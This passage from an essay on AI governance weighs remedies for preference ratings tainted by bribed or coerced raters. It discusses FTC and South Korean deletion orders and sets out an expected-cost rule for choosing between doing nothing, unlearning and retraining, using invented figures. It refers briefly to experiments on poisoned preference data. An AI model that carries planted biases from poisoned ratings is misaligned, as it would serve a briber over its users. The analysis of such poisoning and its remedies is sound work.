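The FTC could have asked for more. Its Rite Aid order required the company to tell outside recipients of its data to delete any models they had derived from it. A similar term would have required OkCupid to tell Clarifai to do the same, although it is unclear what the FTC can do if the recipient refuses. A developer that resells ratings or licenses a reward model could write a duty to delete derived models into its contracts in advance.

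The omission may reflect a change of policy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador called such deletions "the more extreme measures" on the day of the settlement. He also said that all options remained available and that a remedy has to solve the problem. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require deletion either. Two settlements and a conference remark don't amount to a formal change, but developers now have less reason to fear a deletion order than they did in January 2025, when the FTC was still issuing them.

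Other regulators may be moving the opposite way. Lee reports that in January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that predicted which users would run short of money. Alipay had built it with data from about 40 million people who hadn't properly consented.

### A rule for tainted ratings

A developer deciding for itself has more options than a regulator, and can test them. The following rule extends these arguments to ratings, which neither Wilf-Townsend nor Lee discusses. The developer first asks whether the way it obtained the ratings rules out using them at all. If not, it chooses the remedy with the lowest expected cost:

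expected cost = cost of the remedy + share of the risk that remains × p × H

Here p is the chance that the ratings will cause serious harm if the developer does nothing, and H is the size of that harm in dollars.

Suppose, using invented figures, that H is $30 million. Retraining costs $2 million and removes the risk. Unlearning costs $0.2 million and halves the risk, which is a generous assumption because such methods often fail.

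| Remedy | Expected cost if p is 10% | Expected cost if p is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Unlearning | $1.7 million | $3.2 million |
| Retraining | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |

If the chance of harm is 10%, the expected cost of unlearning is $1.7 million, which is $0.2 million for the unlearning itself plus half of 10% of $30 million. Unlearning is the cheapest choice at that level, but retraining is much cheaper at 20%. Both cost $2 million at 12%. Doing nothing is best only if the chance of harm is below about 1.3%.

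The answer at 10% also depends heavily on how well unlearning works. If it removes less than 40% of the risk, retraining is the better choice. A developer that hasn't tested its unlearning method on made-up labels therefore has little basis for choosing it over retraining.

Paying for an investigation before choosing may be worthwhile. Suppose the developer thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 22%, depending on whether the bribed rater worked alone. The average is 12%, so unlearning and retraining both have an expected cost of $2 million. If an investigation could settle which value is right, the developer would unlearn if p is 2%, at an expected cost of $0.5 million, and retrain if p is 22%, at $2 million. The expected cost would then average $1.25 million, so the investigation is worth up to $750,000.

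If the developer has no earlier checkpoint and must spend $80 million to train the model again, retraining is never worthwhile on these figures, even if the harm is certain. The developer would then have a stronger case for keeping its model because it kept poor records. Wilf-Townsend's culpability factor suggests treating the missing checkpoint as the developer's own fault. A regulator or customer could refuse to count the extra $78 million as a hardship and require the developer to withdraw the model from the affected uses.

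### What the sum leaves out

The $30 million should include harm to everyone, but a developer will be tempted to count only its own losses. Suppose it would bear $6 million of the harm and its users the other $24 million. At a 20% chance of harm, the developer's own expected cost is $0.8 million with unlearning and $2 million with retraining, so it chooses unlearning. If it also counted its users' losses, it would choose retraining. An outside reviewer should therefore check whose losses the developer has included. These should include losses to businesses that depend on the model, because withdrawing it suddenly could harm them.

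The estimate of p is likely to be poor. Developers have few past cases to learn from, and the experiments on poisoned preferences gave very different results for different models and targets. The people making the estimate may also want to avoid a delay. Since the choice changes at 12%, someone who wants to keep the model only has to argue the estimate down from 15% to 10%. The developer could guard against this by agreeing on the threshold before anyone estimates the risk. If estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, retraining is more cautious, because it costs $2 million however wrong the estimates are.

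The sum also covers only one incident. If unlearning leaves half the risk in place, a briber may still get much of what it paid for, which makes another bribe more attractive. The developer could add the harm from future bribery to H, but nobody has measured that harm, and a large enough guess would justify any remedy.

Wrongdoing that does users no harm is a harder problem. If coerced ratings are accurate, H is zero and doing nothing is always cheapest. The developer could put a price on using them, say $5 million, but then it would have to accept any coercion that saved more than that. Someone who thinks forced labour is never an acceptable source of training data won't agree that a higher saving changes the answer.

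That is why applying the rule starts with how the developer obtained the ratings, before any costs are counted. A developer that knowingly bought coerced ratings shouldn't be allowed to keep the model on the grounds that retraining is expensive, since it could have avoided that expense by hiring willing raters. If the developer didn't know that the vendor used violence or forced labour, the ratings should still stay out of every future training run, however much using them would save. Costs can still affect how quickly the developer replaces a model already in use. For less serious threats, the developer can apply the three questions from *Grant*, using expected costs only to estimate what users would lose.
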